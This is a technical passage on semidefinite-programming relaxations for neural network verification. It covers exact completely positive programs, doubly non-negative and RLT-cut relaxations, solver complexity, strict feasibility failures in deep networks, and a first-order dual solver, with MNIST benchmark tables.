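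The two-neuron example in the previous section shows that the relaxation can be inexact with one hidden layer and a linear objective. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) also notes that the relaxation is not tight even for single-layer networks, and uses the height of each spherical cap to bound the error in the corresponding unit.

An SDP relaxation can be exact for a linear objective in special cases. *SDP-CROWN* proves this for any linear function of the inputs and their ReLUs when the inputs fill an ℓ2 ball centred at the origin. Each ReLU there acts on a single input, whereas a trained layer mixes inputs. Azuma and colleagues' 2026 paper uses a stronger relaxation to allow some mixing, but only if each unstable neuron shares inputs with at most one other and the pair meets further conditions. In an ordinary fully connected layer, all the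 unstable neurons share inputs because each neuron takes every pixel as input.

A verifier only needs a bound with the right sign, though, not an exact one. Chiu and Zhang came close to exact answers in the ℓ2 tests of the previous section, which used the usual margin objective on networks with two hidden layers. Matrices of rank ten or less were enough to solve the relaxation almost perfectly. Adding activation bounds raised the number of certified images from 757 to 762 on the adversarially trained network, and from 187 to 381 on the ordinarily trained one. Ueda and colleagues showed that the programs for deep networks also tend to lose strict feasibility, which is a separate numerical problem.

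## Which added constraints close the remaining gap?

The relaxation is loose because the rank-one parts of P can violate the ReLU equation in ways that cancel out. Brown and colleagues found a set of constraints that rules out this cancellation and makes the program exact. The exact program is too hard to solve, but we can use it to choose which constraints to add to the ordinary one.

### An exact program over completely positive matrices

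The exact program describes the network using only nonnegative quantities. It splits each unit's weighted sum a into a positive part z and a negative part n = z − a, and it splits each input the same way. Each limit on the input also has a slack variable, equal to the distance to that limit. Let v be the vector containing the constant 1 and all these quantities.

A matrix is completely positive if it is a sum of matrices yyᵀ in which every vector y has only nonnegative entries. The program maximises the margin over completely positive matrices P with P[1] = 1, subject to

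- every linear equation between the quantities, such as z − n = Σ_k W_k x_k + b;
- the square of every such equation, with products replaced by entries of P;
- P[zn] = 0 for the two parts of every unit and every input.

Brown and colleagues proved that the optimal value equals the true maximum if the input set is bounded. Their proof applies a general theorem from Burer (2009). The main idea is to write P as a sum of matrices y_k y_kᵀ and use ξ_k² as weights, where ξ_k is the first entry of y_k. These weights add up to 1 because P[1] = 1. Terms with ξ_k = 0 contribute nothing to the objective.

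1. Dividing y_k by ξ_k gives a candidate set of values for the network. A linear equation fixes the weighted mean of some expression at a number r, and its square fixes the weighted mean of the squared expression at r². The variance is therefore zero, and every candidate satisfies the equation.
2. P[zn] is a sum of products of nonnegative numbers. If the sum is zero, every product is zero, so every candidate satisfies the ReLU equation.
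3. Each candidate is therefore a real pass through the network from a permitted input. The objective is a weighted average of their margins, which cannot exceed the largest margin.

The program is convex and all its other constraints are linear, so verification is hard only because P must be completely positive. Even testing whether a given matrix is completely positive is NP-hard.

### The doubly non-negative relaxation

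A doubly non-negative matrix is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries. Every completely positive matrix has both properties. The converse holds for matrices with up to four rows but can fail for larger ones. Requiring the matrix to be doubly non-negative instead of completely positive therefore gives a relaxation, which is an ordinary SDP. It is the lowest level of a hierarchy of increasingly tight and large SDPs. Step 1 of the argument above still works because it needs only P ⪰ 0, but Step 2 can fail because the vectors y_k may now have negative entries.

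Brown and colleagues found that this relaxation was often exact on their small random networks. Its median gap was orders of magnitude smaller than those of the 2018 program, DeepSDP, and the program with triangle inequalities.

They also argue that removing any constraint listed for the exact program changes the problem, even if P is completely positive. To measure the effect, they removed constraints from the doubly non-negative program one kind at a time. Without nonnegative entries, the relative error ranged from 243 to 51,000. Without the squares of the network equations, it ranged from 63 to 40,000. Dropping the linear input constraints increased the error least and sometimes left the bound exact. The earlier relaxations also lack some of the listed constraints, but they had far smaller errors than these because their activation bounds partly compensate.

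The 2018 program and DeepSDP don't need the squared network equations that Brown and colleagues list as missing from them. Both programs substitute the weighted sum directly instead of giving it a separate variable n, so every rank-one part satisfies the network equations automatically. Brown and colleagues' rewritten versions introduce n but keep only the linear equation, which makes them looser. For a single unit with an input between −1 and 1, the original program allows an output of at most ½ at x = 0, while the rewritten one allows anything below 1. If the experiments used the rewritten versions, they overstate the gaps of both programs. The 2018 program does lack nonnegative products, and DeepSDP includes only some of them.

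### One product worked through

Requiring a matrix entry to be nonnegative amounts to multiplying two valid inequalities. The result is an RLT cut, named after the reformulation-linearisation technique.

Take the two-neuron example again, with z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and inputs between −ε and ε. The true maximum of z₁ + z₂ is 2ε and the semidefinite bound is 2.41ε. Two inequalities that always hold are z₁ − x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and ε + x₂ ≥ 0. Their product is

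εz₁ − εx₁ − εx₂ + x₂z₁ − x₁x₂ − x₂² ≥ 0,

and the RLT cut replaces each product of two variables with its matrix entry:

εP[z₁] − εP[x₁] − εP[x₂] + P[x₂z₁] − P[x₁x₂] − P[x₂x₂] ≥ 0.

With ε = 1, the semidefinite optimum has P[z₁] = 1.21, P[x₁] = 1, P[x₂] = 0, P[x₂z₁] = 0.5, P[x₁x₂] = 0 and P[x₂x₂] = 1. The cut's left-hand side is −0.29 at these values, so the cut excludes this solution. Adding the cut and its mirror image for z₂ lowers the bound to (√10 − 1)ε, or about 2.16ε. The new optimal matrix satisfies every other product of the inequalities z ≥ 0, z ≥ a and the input limits, so adding those products does not lower the bound further.

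Multiplying an inequality by itself does not tighten the relaxation. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*, by Ma and Sojoudi, proves that P ⪰ 0 already implies the product of z − a ≥ 0 with itself. The paper concludes that RLT cuts only add computing time. That conclusion is too broad, because the proof does not cover products of two different inequalities, like the one in the example above.

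The doubly non-negative program contains all the pairwise products. Brown and colleagues proved that multiplying any two of its inequalities adds no new constraint, since the product of their slack variables is already a nonnegative entry of P. Including every product makes the program large. A network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden units has 2,568 nonnegative quantities if we describe each input by its distances to its two limits, and these have about 3.3 million pairwise products.

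### A low-rank solver for the doubly non-negative program

Zhang and colleagues try to avoid this computational burden with a solver they call (DNN)². It writes P as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns, which is called Burer–Monteiro factorisation. Such a P is automatically positive semidefinite, and the number of variables grows linearly rather than quadratically with the number of rows of P. But the problem is no longer convex, so the solver may stop at a local optimum, whose value is not a valid bound.

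To certify that a solution is a global optimum of the relaxation, one can form a matrix S from the multipliers at that solution and check that S ⪰ 0. For the 2018 program, the multipliers are normally unique, and S follows from a system of linear equations. In the doubly non-negative program, many entries of P are zero at once, so there are many valid sets of multipliers, and the set the solver returns may not give S ⪰ 0 even at a global optimum. Zhang and colleagues therefore search the valid sets for one that maximizes the smallest eigenvalue of S, and the search can stop as soon as it finds a set that gives S ⪰ 0.

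They tested the method on random networks with two inputs. On the one-layer networks of Brown and colleagues, it found the exact answer in 95% of cases. They then varied the width of networks with one hidden layer and the depth of networks with four units per hidden layer, testing 100 networks per setting. The doubly non-negative relaxation was exact in all but two instances, while the 2018 program became looser as the networks grew. The two-column solver reached the relaxation's optimum in 84% to 100% of instances, depending on the setting, and no suboptimal solution passed the certificate's check.

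With two columns, the method can succeed only where the relaxation is exact. The rows of Y are vectors in a plane, and because the entries of P are nonnegative, no two rows are more than 90° apart. All the rows therefore fit in a quarter-plane, which can be rotated to make every entry of Y nonnegative. P is then completely positive, and its value is an average of margins that real inputs attain. The solver is in effect an attack, a search for bad inputs, unless it also produces a certificate, which proves the exact answer. Closing the rare remaining cases would require more columns, and Zhang and colleagues have not yet developed a procedure for adding them.

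Finding the certificate is also the most computationally demanding step. Zhang and colleagues do it by solving an SDP as large as the original, and they leave a faster method to future work. Their timing comparison covers only the search for Y. On a toy network with a single permitted input and k hidden layers of k units, this search time grew slowly, while a standard solver for the full program ran out of memory at k = 11. It is not yet known whether the relaxation stays exact on larger, trained networks.

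### Adding products a few at a time

A cheaper option is to add only some of the products. Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* (2022), start from the program of Batten and colleagues, which includes the triangle inequalities and splits P into one smaller matrix per pair of neighbouring layers. For a unit z between 0 and u_z and a value x between l and u in the previous layer, they add the cuts that come from

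z(x − l) ≥ 0, z(u − x) ≥ 0 and (u_z − z)(x − l) ≥ 0.

A layer with 784 inputs and 500 units has about 1.2 million of these cuts. For each unit, the algorithm ranks the values in the previous layer by the size of their weights and adds the cuts for the largest first. It starts with 10% of the cuts, solves the program, and goes on to 20% only if the image is still unverified. Adding cuts cannot make the bound worse. On random networks with 4 to 10 hidden layers of 15 units, the first 20% of the cuts gave most of the improvement.

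The selection leaves out some useful products. In the two-neuron example, the optimum of the plain program satisfies all three kinds of cut, so the bound stays at 2.41ε. Lan and colleagues discard the products (z_i − a_i)(z_j − a_j) ≥ 0 because, they argue, P ⪰ 0 implies them. Ma and Sojoudi proved this for i = j, but it fails for i ≠ j. At the example's optimum with ε = 1, the entry for the product of the two different units is −0.21.

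### Non-convex cuts

RLT cuts are linear in P. Another approach works directly on the condition the relaxation drops. Take any fixed weighted sum of the network's values, and let m be its value in the relaxation and M the variable that stands in for its square. The condition P ⪰ 0 guarantees M ≥ m². An actual input also satisfies M ≤ m², but this constraint is not convex.

Ma and Sojoudi approximate this set with chords. They solve two SDPs to find the range of m and divide it into equal pieces. On a piece from p to q, the parabola lies below its chord, so

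M ≤ (p + q)m − pq.

Every real input satisfies this for the piece that contains its m. The algorithm then uses a linear program to search for an inequality that holds on every piece but that the current solution violates. If it finds one, it adds the inequality to the SDP, solves the SDP again and repeats the search. The weighted sums come from the eigenvectors along which M exceeds m² the most.

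The bound never gets worse from one round to the next. The paper also states that the gap tends to zero as the numbers of pieces and rounds go to infinity, but its proof is incomplete. The proof assumes that, with enough pieces, some inequality always excludes a solution in which M exceeds m². Suppose m lies between −1 and 1, and the solution has m = 0 and M = 1. This point can be the average of two actual inputs, with m = −1 and m = 1. Any linear inequality that holds for both inputs also holds for their average, so adding pieces cannot exclude it. In that case the objective is also an average of values at actual inputs, so the cut is unnecessary, but the proof does not show that the method stops improving only in such cases.

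The experiments use Iris, a dataset that classifies flowers by four measurements. With 5 hidden layers, the relaxation without cuts certified every test point. With 10, it certified none, and adding the cuts raised the share to 80%. With 15, the cuts raised it from none to 60% using 5 division points and to 100% using 20. The percentages are consistent with testing only five flowers per network. On the network with 10 hidden layers, each flower took 143 to 166 seconds, more than half of it spent on the linear programs that generate cuts. Ma and Sojoudi acknowledge that the method takes exponential time in the worst case.

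### An iteratively enhanced relaxation

*Iteratively Enhanced Semidefinite Relaxations for Efficient Neural Network Verification* (Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, 2023) keeps the non-convex condition but imposes it on only one weighted sum per matrix. For the last pair of layers, this sum is essentially the right class's lead over a wrong class, which is the margin with its sign reversed. The relaxation represents the lead by g and its square by a separate variable G. The enhanced relaxation adds the constraint G = g² and minimizes g. If the minimum is positive, the wrong class cannot win.

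The algorithm replaces this non-convex problem with a series of SDPs. It begins with a target δ equal to the lower bound on g from the layer relaxation, and then minimises

G − 2δg + δ² = (G − g²) + (g − δ)²

subject to g ≥ δ and the constraints of the layer relaxation. The left-hand side is linear in G and g, and the right-hand side shows that it is never negative. If the minimum J is zero, the target is the answer. Otherwise the algorithm raises δ by √J and solves again. It cannot overshoot. The true answer g* satisfies G = g*², so it gives the objective the value (g* − δ)². J is at most this, and hence δ + √J ≤ g*.

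For the earlier layers, the weighted sums involve only units that are always active. Replacing each of these units with its weighted sum would enforce the same conditions.

The bounds converge to the optimum of the enhanced relaxation, which can still differ from the true answer. In the two-neuron example, the vector representing z₁ + z₂ already lies along **e** at the semidefinite optimum, so the new equation holds and the bound stays at 2.41ε. Ma and Sojoudi had warned that a condition on the objective alone is often satisfied already. In their Iris tests, a method of this kind certified no more points than the plain relaxation.

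### Results on MNIST

In both papers, Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio tested mostly the same networks on the first 100 MNIST images. The table gives the percentage of images proved robust and the average solver time per image. The first three networks are from the 2018 experiments. β-CROWN is the branch-and-bound method used in α,β-CROWN.

| Network | ε | Survived PGD | Layer relaxation | With RLT cuts | Iterative method | β-CROWN |
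|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 0.1 | 94 | 91 (1,866 s) | 94 (3,622 s) | 92 (2,471 s) | 88 (8 s) |
| LP-trained | 0.1 | 80 | 80 (145 s) | 80 (159 s) | 80 (203 s) | 80 (0.1 s) |
| Gradient-trained | 0.1 | 84 | 84 (6,643 s) | 84 (11,141 s) | 84 (10,612 s) | 76 (65 s) |
| 5 hidden layers of 100 | 0.026 | 91 | 75 (1,414 s) | 90 (3,297 s) | 83 (3,749 s) | 78 (238 s) |
| 8 hidden layers of 100 | 0.026 | 86 | 35 (446 s) | 70 (10,800 s) | 47 (625 s) | 69 (461 s) |
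| 7 hidden layers of 1,024 | 0.1 | 89 | 83 (1,883 s) | 82 (5,883 s) | 86 (2,509 s) | – |
| 7 hidden layers of 1,024 | 0.3 | 34 | 28 (404 s) | 26 (761 s) | 33 (817 s) | – |

The times for the RLT cuts come from a different machine and, unlike most of the percentages, from runs with looser activation bounds. In the same setting, the cuts took 1.1 to 2.5 times as long as the layer relaxation, and the iterative method took 1.3 to 2.7 times as long.

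The cuts helped most on the two deeper networks with 100 units per layer, where they verified 15 and 35 more images than the layer relaxation. The 2023 paper calls its method provably tighter than the RLT method, but this holds only if the program also includes the RLT cuts. Without them, the iterative method verified fewer images than the RLT method on three of the five smaller networks and the same number on the other two. It verified more on the two large networks, but the RLT runs there used the looser activation bounds.

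The 2022 paper's abstract reports an improvement from 0% to 82% on a network of roughly 10,000 units. The 0% is the linear relaxation's result. Interval arithmetic alone proved 80% on that network, which was trained to make interval bounds tight.

For the network with eight hidden layers, the 2022 paper appears to give a radius of 0.015 instead of 0.026, although the PGD accuracy is the same in both papers. On this network, β-CROWN verified almost as many images as the RLT cuts in a small fraction of the time. *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* (Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio) adds linear constraints built from eigenvectors and closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases.

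## Why do general-purpose solvers fail on these programs?

Most general-purpose solvers for semidefinite programs use interior-point methods. These are accurate and need few iterations, but each iteration takes a lot of time and memory. On deep networks they can also fail numerically, even when the program fits in memory.

The matrix P has n rows and n² entries, where n is one more than the total number of inputs and hidden units. Chiu and Zhang point out that an MNIST classifier with only 200 hidden units needs a matrix of almost a million entries, which is close to the limit of MOSEK, a leading commercial solver. Storing a million numbers takes only 8 megabytes, so the main burden is the work the solver does with the matrix at every step.

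### What an interior-point method does in each step

Write the program as maximising ⟨C, P⟩ subject to ⟨A_k, P⟩ = b_k for m constraints and P ⪰ 0. An inequality becomes an equation once it has a nonnegative slack variable. The dual has one multiplier y_k per constraint:

minimise Σ_k b_k y_k subject to S ⪰ 0, where S = Σ_k y_k A_k − C.

An interior-point method replaces the condition S ⪰ 0 with a penalty and minimises

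Σ_k b_k y_k − μ log det S

for a sequence of shrinking weights μ. The penalty grows without limit as S approaches a singular matrix, which keeps the multipliers strictly inside the permitted set.

The first section's example, maximising x subject to x² ≤ 4, shows the path the method follows. Its dual minimises t while keeping the matrix with rows (t − 4λ, −½) and (−½, λ) positive semidefinite. For a given μ, the penalised minimum is at t = μ + √(μ² + 4). The bound is 3.24 for μ = 1, 2.10 for μ = 0.1 and 2.01 for μ = 0.01, approaching the true optimum of 2 as μ shrinks.

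To move along this path, the solver uses Newton's method, which approximates the penalised objective by a quadratic function and jumps to that function's minimum. Jiang, Kathuria and colleagues (2020), in *A Faster Interior Point Method for Semidefinite Programming*, break the step into its parts:

1. Invert the n×n matrix S, which takes about n³ operations.
2. Build an m×m matrix H, whose entry for constraints j and k is the trace of S⁻¹A_jS⁻¹A_k. Multiplying every A_k by the inverse takes mn³ operations, and the m² traces take n² each.
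3. Solve a system of m linear equations with H, which takes about m³ operations.

The survey *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* (2021) gives the same totals for one iteration: time of order n³m + n²m² + m³ and memory of order n² + m². The number of iterations grows like √n in theory, but *Complexity of Chordal Conversion for Sparse Semidefinite Programs with Small Treewidth* (Zhang, 2023) states that it hardly depends on n in practice.

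Interior-point methods cannot take advantage of a simple solution. When an optimal P has rank one, n numbers describe it. But Majumdar, Hall and Ahmadi (2019), in *A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming*, explain that the iterates lie in the interior of the feasible set, so they are large dense matrices whatever the solution looks like.

### Cubic or sixth power?

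Published estimates of how solving time scales with network size n range from n³ to n⁶, so doubling the size multiplies the time by a factor of 8 to 64. The estimates differ mainly because they assume different numbers of constraints.

| Cost of one iteration | Main operation | Constraints assumed |
|---|---|---|
| n³ time, n² memory | Inverting or factoring an n×n matrix | About n, with their structure exploited |
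| n⁴ time, n² memory | Building H from general dense constraints | About n |
| n⁶ time, n⁴ memory | Building and factoring H | About n² |

The cubic figure is a minimum. Zhang (2023) derives it from the dense n×n iterates alone and concludes that n can be at most a few thousand in practice. Chiu and Zhang (2024), in *Well-conditioned Primal-Dual Interior-point Method for Accurate Low-rank Semidefinite Programming*, show that when the solution has low rank, a solver can in theory reach n³ time and n² memory by solving the Newton equations approximately with an inner iterative method instead of factoring H.

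The n⁶ figure is a worst case. Dathathri and colleagues quote n⁶ time and n⁴ memory for interior-point methods, and about 10 petabytes for a network with 10,000 activations. The memory figure matches the size of H if there is one constraint for each distinct entry of P. With n = 10,000, m is then about 50 million, and half of a symmetric m×m matrix of 8-byte numbers takes 10 petabytes.

The 2018 program has far fewer constraints. Each hidden unit has three ReLU constraints, and each input or hidden unit has at most one constraint from its limits, so m is at most about 4n. For 10,000 activations, half of H would take about 6 gigabytes, which fits on a workstation. Every constraint comes from a product of two linear expressions, such as z(z − a), so each A_k has rank at most two. A solver that uses this low rank can build H in about n³ operations.

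Raghunathan and colleagues solved the programs in their 2018 experiments on a four-core machine, so they could not have used one constraint per matrix entry. For a network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden units, the matrix has 1,285 rows and the program has 2,285 constraints, and half of H takes about 21 megabytes. With one constraint for each of the matrix's 826,000 distinct entries, half of H would take 2.7 terabytes.

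The worst case does apply to some programs, though. For the same network, the doubly non-negative relaxation of the previous section has a constraint for each of about 3.3 million products, and half of H would take about 44 terabytes. With only 10% of the RLT cuts for this layer, half of H would still take nearly 60 gigabytes, which is a good reason to add the cuts gradually. The modelling software can also make m large. If it treats each distinct entry of P as a free variable in the dual form above, m is about n²/2 however few constraints the network has.

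*Modified Interior-Point Method for Large-and-Sparse Low-Rank Semidefinite Programs* (2017) demonstrates the worst case on matrix completion, the task of filling in a table from its known entries. Each known entry adds a constraint, so m can grow like n². On a workstation with 16 gigabytes of memory, a standard solver ran out of memory when n reached about 800. A modified solver that never builds H solved a problem with n = 5,024 and m = 631,000 in about eight hours. Storing H for that problem would have taken 1,600 gigabytes.

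Jiang and colleagues also count iterations. The classic method described above then takes a total time of n^4.5 when m = n and n^6.5 when m = n², according to their paper. Their algorithm lowers these to n^3.5 and about n^5.25, but the analysis assumes fast matrix multiplication.

### One program per wrong class

The nine programs for an image with ten possible labels differ only in their objective C, but changing C changes S and H at every step, so the solver has to repeat nearly all the work for each program. It can stop early if the image fails against one class, but verifying a robust image requires solving all nine. Boyer and colleagues replace the nine programs with a single one, described in a later section.

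General-purpose solvers are slow even on small networks. Raghunathan and colleagues needed 25 minutes per image with MOSEK. At that rate, 1,000 test images take more than 17 days on one four-core machine. If the 25 minutes covers only one wrong class, a robust image takes almost four hours, because the solver must rule out all nine.

Zhang's 2020 paper on tightness also used MOSEK, on a four-core Intel Xeon with 32 gigabytes of memory. The network had three hidden layers of 50 units and took images of 7×7 pixels, so P had only 200 rows. Each program still took 5 to 20 minutes. The matrix is less than a sixth as wide as the ones from 2018, so its size alone cannot explain these times. The form of the program may be the reason, since using one variable per entry of P would make m 20,100 instead of about 450.

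Dathathri and colleagues list the interior-point method as computationally infeasible for their convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Those networks had roughly 10,000 to 20,000 activations, so the researchers used a first-order solver, which the next section covers.

### Strict feasibility

A program in the form above is strictly feasible if some positive definite P (one whose eigenvalues are all above zero) satisfies all its constraints with positive slack variables. If a program and its dual are both strictly feasible, both have optimal solutions and their optimal values are equal. Interior-point solvers depend on this because they stop when the gap between the primal and dual objective values is close to zero.

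Suppose we change the example slightly and maximise x subject to X ≤ 0, with the matrix of rows (1, x) and (x, X) positive semidefinite. Then x and X must both be 0, so the maximum is 0. The only permitted matrix is singular, so the program is not strictly feasible. The dual bound for a multiplier λ is 1/(4λ), which approaches 0 only as λ goes to infinity, so a solver that looks for the best multiplier has to keep increasing λ.

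Rounding errors also have a disproportionate effect here. If the limit on X is 10⁻⁸ instead of 0, the maximum rises to 10⁻⁴, ten thousand times the change in the limit. If the limit is −10⁻⁸, no matrix satisfies the constraints. *The many faces of degeneracy in conic optimization* (2017) describes the same problems in general: without strict feasibility, the dual may give little information about the original program, and small changes in the data can make the original infeasible.

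### Interior-point vanishing

Ueda and colleagues use the term "interior-point vanishing" for the loss of strict feasibility in deep networks. To test for it, they solve another SDP, which finds the feasible matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is as large as possible. The original program is strictly feasible exactly when that eigenvalue is positive.

They ran the test on networks with 20 units per layer, trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. To make the programs small enough for 512-bit arithmetic, they shrank the images to 5×5 pixels. Each dataset had 50 problems per depth, from five networks and ten images. The table gives the MNIST results.

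| Layers | Test programs solved | Average of the largest possible smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 98% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | 98% | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 8 | 98% | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 18% | Zero to within numerical error |
| 12 | 2% | Zero to within numerical error |
| 16 | 0% | – |

The results on Fashion-MNIST were similar. Up to eight layers, every two extra layers divide the MNIST value by between 12 and 23.

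Ueda and colleagues give two theoretical reasons, but neither fully explains this decline. The first concerns units that never become active. If a unit's upper activation bound is zero, the program forces the unit's diagonal entry in P to be zero, so P cannot be positive definite. However, the researchers remove all such units beforehand. They add that this preprocessing misses some inactive units, but those units have positive computed bounds, so the constraint does not force their entries to zero.

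Their second reason is a theorem that gives an upper bound on the smallest eigenvalue when some unit has very small incoming weights. This bound is at least the squared length of the vector containing that unit's weights and constant. The theorem could therefore explain the value at eight layers only if this vector were shorter than 0.0001, which is tiny for a unit with 20 inputs.

Solvers may also fail because some units are only just unstable. If a unit's output z lies between 0 and u, the activation bound keeps the vector **z** within u/2 of the point ½u**e**, so the smallest eigenvalue of P is at most u²/4. Preprocessing does not remove a unit with u = 0.0001, but such a unit limits this eigenvalue to 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. A deeper network has more units, so it is more likely to contain one like this.

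The activation bounds cannot be the whole cause, though. When Ueda and colleagues removed them from the hidden layers, the average still fell from 5 × 10⁻⁵ at two layers to 2 × 10⁻⁸ at eight. When they removed the ReLU equations instead, the average fell to 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ at 16 layers but stayed positive.

In many networks the interior probably becomes extremely thin without disappearing. If every hidden unit switches between active and inactive within the permitted set, averaging vvᵀ over all permitted inputs gives a matrix that satisfies the constraints. This matrix is positive definite unless some fixed weighted sum of the constant, the inputs and the activations is zero for every input, which would be a coincidence. But for a solver working to a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, a very thin interior is hardly better than none.

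### Five remedies and how well they worked

Ueda and colleagues tried five changes to the program:

- **ε-SDP** allows each ReLU equation to be off by up to 0.01.
- **LeakySDP** lets a unit with a negative input a have a slightly negative output, down to 0.01a.
- **B-Remove** drops the activation bounds from the hidden layers.
- **D-Scale** rescales the rows and columns of P using the upper activation bounds.
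- **W-Scale** rescales each hidden layer's weights so that no unit's weights are very small, and compensates in the last layer.

The first three methods loosen the relaxation, so their bounds remain valid. The two scaling methods leave the optimal value unchanged and might reduce rounding errors. They cannot restore a lost interior, because rescaling the rows and columns of a singular matrix leaves it singular.

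The comparison used the 35 MNIST networks described earlier, with full-size images and double-precision arithmetic. Each depth had 50 problems, each with one image and one randomly chosen wrong class. A problem counted as solved if the duality gap fell below 10⁻⁶. The last two columns show results for the original program and the tightened version by Batten and colleagues, both unmodified.

| Layers | B-Remove | ε-SDP | LeakySDP | D-Scale | W-Scale | 2018 program | Batten and colleagues |
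|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 82% | 88% | 88% | 98% | 82% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 4% | 8% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| 12 | 100% | 78% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's main result is that its new methods solve 88% of the problems that existing methods could not. The reported rates imply that the 2018 program failed on 144 of the 350 problems, or 41%, and that B-Remove alone solved 127 of them. A problem counts as solved if the solver converged, whether or not the bound proved the image robust. Unlike B-Remove, ε-SDP weakened the bound considerably on the problems where optimal values could be compared.

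There is less evidence that the same failure affects standard benchmark networks. Ueda and colleagues tested four of them in double precision, using one problem for each. Two gave small positive values, about 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, at least as large as the averages for the two-layer networks that caused no trouble. The other two values were slightly negative, including −1.8 × 10⁻⁴ for a network with nine layers. With an error that large, it is impossible to tell whether a thin interior exists. Lan and colleagues obtained useful semidefinite bounds on a network with eight hidden layers of 100 units, so depth alone does not make these programs unusable.

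The outcome also depends on the solver. Ueda and colleagues used SDPA, an open-source solver, because they saw MOSEK accept solutions that violated equations by about 10⁻⁶. Accepting such errors can let a solver finish where a stricter one stalls, but its answer then needs a separate check before it counts as a proof.

The standard remedy for a missing interior is facial reduction, which rewrites the program over a smaller matrix that can be positive definite. Deleting the row and column of an inactive unit is a simple case. Ueda and colleagues did not try the general procedure, which requires solving further SDPs that can also have numerical problems. They expect a missing interior to cause even more trouble for first-order solvers, but they tested only interior-point methods.

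## How can the program be solved without storing its matrix?

An interior-point method has to store the matrix P and solve a large linear system at every step. Two methods avoid both. Dathathri and colleagues built SDP-FO, a first-order solver, which uses only gradients. It searches over the multipliers of the dual problem and uses the matrix only to multiply vectors. Chiu and Zhang keep the original problem but replace P with a factor that has only a few columns.

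### The dual as an eigenvalue problem

Let x contain all N inputs and activations of the network, rescaled so that the activation bounds of every entry become −1 and 1. Every constraint in the 2018 program is at most quadratic, so the Lagrangian has the form

L(x, λ) = c(λ) + g(λ)ᵀx + ½xᵀH(λ)x.

Here λ is the list of multipliers. The number c, the vector g and the matrix H are each a linear function of λ plus a constant.

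For any λ, the maximum of L over the box −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 is a valid bound on the margin. This maximum can still be hard to compute, because H may have positive eigenvalues. SDP-FO bounds it with a second list of multipliers, κ₀, …, κ_N. Let v = (1, x), and let M(λ) be the matrix with rows (0, gᵀ) and (g, H), so that L = c + ½vᵀMv. No entry of v exceeds 1 in absolute value, so ½Σκ_i(1 − v_i²) is nonnegative whenever every κ_i is. Adding it to L gives

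L ≤ c + ½Σκ_i − ½vᵀAv, where A = diag(κ) − M(λ).

If A ⪰ 0, the last term cannot raise the right-hand side, and c + ½Σκ_i is a valid bound. Enforcing A ⪰ 0 directly would require a full eigenvalue decomposition at every step, so SDP-FO repairs the multipliers instead. Suppose the smallest eigenvalue of A is −δ, with δ > 0. Raising every κ_i by δ raises every eigenvalue of A by δ, which makes the smallest one zero. The repaired bound is

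f(λ, κ) = c(λ) + ½Σ_i(κ_i + δ),

with δ = 0 if A has no negative eigenvalue.

The function f gives a valid bound for all nonnegative multipliers λ and κ, and its minimum equals the optimum of the 2018 program. The solver can therefore minimise f subject only to the multipliers being nonnegative, which it enforces by setting negative entries to zero. A lack of strict feasibility may slow the search, but every bound it produces is still valid.

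### What a negative eigenvalue adds

Take a single unit z = max(0, x), with x and z both between −1 and 1, and maximise z. Give the ReLU constraint z(x − z) ≥ 0 the multiplier 1 and set the rest of λ to zero. Then L = z + xz − z², and A has the rows

(κ₀, 0, −1), (0, κ₁, −1), (−1, −1, κ₂ + 2).

The table shows the bound for several choices of κ. The true maximum is 1.

| κ | Value before repair | Smallest eigenvalue | Repaired bound |
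|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0.9, 0) | 0.9 | −0.067 | 1.001 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | −0.351 | 1.026 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | −0.732 | 1.098 |

The first row is the certificate worked by hand in the section on robust control, multiplied by −2. In the other rows, the value before repair is below 1, so it is not a correct bound. The repair always restores a correct bound by adding 3/2 times the absolute value of the negative eigenvalue. The factor is 3/2 because the matrix has three rows.

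For a network with N activations and inputs, the factor is (N + 1)/2. With N = 10,000, an eigenvalue of −0.001 adds 5 to the bound, which would make most robustness proofs fail. The solver therefore needs much more accurate eigenvalues for large networks than for small ones.

The multipliers κ₁, …, κ_N are redundant in theory, since λ already covers the activation bounds, and some optimal solution sets all these multipliers to zero. Dathathri and colleagues keep them because they smooth the early part of the search, when A would otherwise often have large negative eigenvalues. In some runs, they later push these multipliers towards zero.

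### Finding the eigenvector with passes through the network

To improve the multipliers, the solver needs the gradient of f, which it computes from the eigenvector v* for the smallest eigenvalue of A. Lanczos iteration approximates v*. It starts from some vector v, computes Av, A(Av) and so on, and returns the unit-length combination u of these vectors that makes uᵀAu smallest. In the last row of the table, multiplying the starting vector (0, 0, 1) by A gives (−1, −1, 2), and a combination of these two vectors is already the exact eigenvector.

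Lanczos iteration uses only the products of A with vectors, so the entries of A are not needed. If a vector v has first entry v₀ and remaining entries w, then Mv has first entry gᵀw and remaining entries v₀g + Hw. Here g is the gradient of the Lagrangian L at x = 0, and Hw is the derivative of the number wᵀ∇L. Standard machine-learning software computes both by backpropagation, the procedure used to train networks. Computing Hw takes about twice as long as an ordinary forward and backward pass.

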